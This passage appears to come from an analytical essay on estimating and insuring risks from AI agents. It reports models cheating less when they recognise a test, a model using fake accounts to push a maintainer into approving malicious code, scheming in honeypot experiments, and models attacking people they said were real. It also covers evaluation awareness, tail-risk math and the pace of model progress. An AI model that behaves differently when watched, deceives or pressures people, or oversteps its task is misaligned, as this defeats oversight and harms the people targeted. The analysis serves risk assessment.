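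These are extreme cases, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it or acting on it. There is some evidence that recognizing a test can change behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added a line to a task saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative and comes from a single task.

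The reply is that a model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. A model that always acts as if the consequences may be real, as Anthropic encourages its models to do, will behave the same in tests and in use. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind paper, supports both sides. It set traps for AI models in real software projects and found that awareness of a test typically reduced scheming (covert action toward a goal the developer doesn't share), but that some models took the bait even after recognizing it.

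Developers can measure what the reply describes, but Anthropic has not published enough to settle the question for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's audit found that awareness of a test shaped at least one choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company said little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

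A test can also overstate the danger if the model recognizes it as a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They still recommend treating such behavior as important evidence. That seems right because in July the model had reasoned this way about real people.

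Newer models behaved better in the exercise, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The difference matters to an insurer because only better training would justify a lower estimate of failures in real use. Counts of failures in real use, like Zhang's, avoid this problem, but they work only for failures common enough to count. Test recognition is therefore a modest problem for estimating routine failures and a serious one for estimating rare, severe AI behavior.

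### Whether an AI system is an intelligent adversary

An intelligent adversary observes defenses and chooses targets and methods in response. An agent that gives wrong tax advice doesn't fit this definition, because its errors don't shift to another client when the firm adds a filter. Mythos 5's behavior in AISI's exercise comes much closer. When it needed the maintainer's approval, it created accounts to press for it. The definition doesn't require malice, or even a goal of the system's own. Mythos 5 was apparently still trying to complete the exercise, so the incident is better evidence of unintended methods than of an unintended final goal.

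Adversarial risk analysis would then need estimates of the system's goals and beliefs, and experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that these are hard to get by asking. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An analyst who took these answers as the model's beliefs would have to decide whether the model gave little weight to the harm or whether its answers didn't reflect what guided its actions.

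Unlike terrorism analysts, AI researchers can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail. *AutoHoney* varied the goals it gave to models in this way. Whether a model had a goal mattered more than which goal it had, and even "promote mechanical pencils" produced substantial scheming. If that holds more widely, a modeler might not need to know an AI system's exact goal to estimate how often it will scheme. But the researchers supplied the goals, so the experiment can't show how often models acquire unintended ones. Unlike a thousand criminals, a thousand copies of one model may also share a goal and so could act together.

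For now, it makes sense to assume an intelligent adversary when choosing defenses against a capable AI agent, because this gives a cautious upper limit on the loss without requiring a probability for each goal the agent might have. Setting an insurance price requires those probabilities, and there isn't yet enough evidence to estimate them.

### A year of insurance and two years of progress

Analysts can model a fast-changing risk if they update their estimates just as fast, but most commercial insurance policies last a year. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. One year therefore brought roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace, according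 to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Two years, the length of DHS's cycle for assessing bioterrorism, would bring about four.

The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. Even at 1.4, a one-year policy would cover almost 17 months of progress at the earlier pace. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so an insurer can't assume that the pace will stay the same.

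Suppose expected losses from misuse grow by 50% with each year of progress at the earlier pace. An insurer that prices a one-year policy on the first day's risk will then face losses averaging 23% more than it charged for. If progress doubles in speed, losses will average 54% more, and the insurer would have to sell six-month policies to get back to 23%. However, METR measured ability rather than losses, and a better agent may make fewer mistakes, so the old price could be too high for routine failures. The insurer would at least notice this soon, because routine claims are frequent.

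Developers also replace their models during a policy's term. A one-year policy that began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would have had almost five months left in mid-November. By then, the company had released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Outside testing doesn't always keep up with new releases. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the company released that version without the institute's tests.

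For an AI system with an unintended goal, even an update with every new version might not be enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make past versions a poor guide to the next one. Developers can also be slow to recognize a change that has already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

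### Averages without a ceiling

An average is useful only if the largest losses don't dominate it. Suppose every loss is at least $1 million, and the chance that a loss reaches *x* million dollars is x^(−a). If losses can't exceed a ceiling of *M* million dollars, the average loss in millions is

1 + (1 − M^(1−a)) / (a − 1)

or 1 + ln M when *a* is exactly 1.

| Value of *a* | Average with a $1 billion ceiling | Average with a $1 trillion ceiling |
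|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | $3.3 million | $3.5 million |
| 1 | $7.9 million | $14.8 million |
| 0.8 | $15.9 million | $75.2 million |

When the tail exponent *a* is 1.4, as in Clauset and Woodard's power law for deaths in terrorist attacks, the maximum death toll the analyst assumes hardly affects the average, but when *a* is 0.8, the average depends mostly on that maximum. There have been too few severe AI-assisted attacks to estimate *a* for them, and it could fall if AI made very large attacks easier.

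For routine AI failures, the policy limit caps what an insurer can lose on each policy, so the insurer can calculate its average loss and the capital it needs, provided it accounts for one fault affecting many customers. For severe misuse, the limit still caps the insurer's loss but does not reduce the harm to the public. The largest possible loss to society might be the value of a regional power grid in one attack and millions of lives in another, so an average is much more useful for the attack on the grid than for the one that could kill millions.

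The harm from an AI system with an unintended goal might have no limit short of everyone's death. If experts' estimates of the yearly chance of that outcome ranged from one in a million to one in a thousand, the expected deaths would range from about 8,000 to 8 million a year. Each figure is the guessed probability multiplied by the world's population, so it gives an official no more information than the guess.
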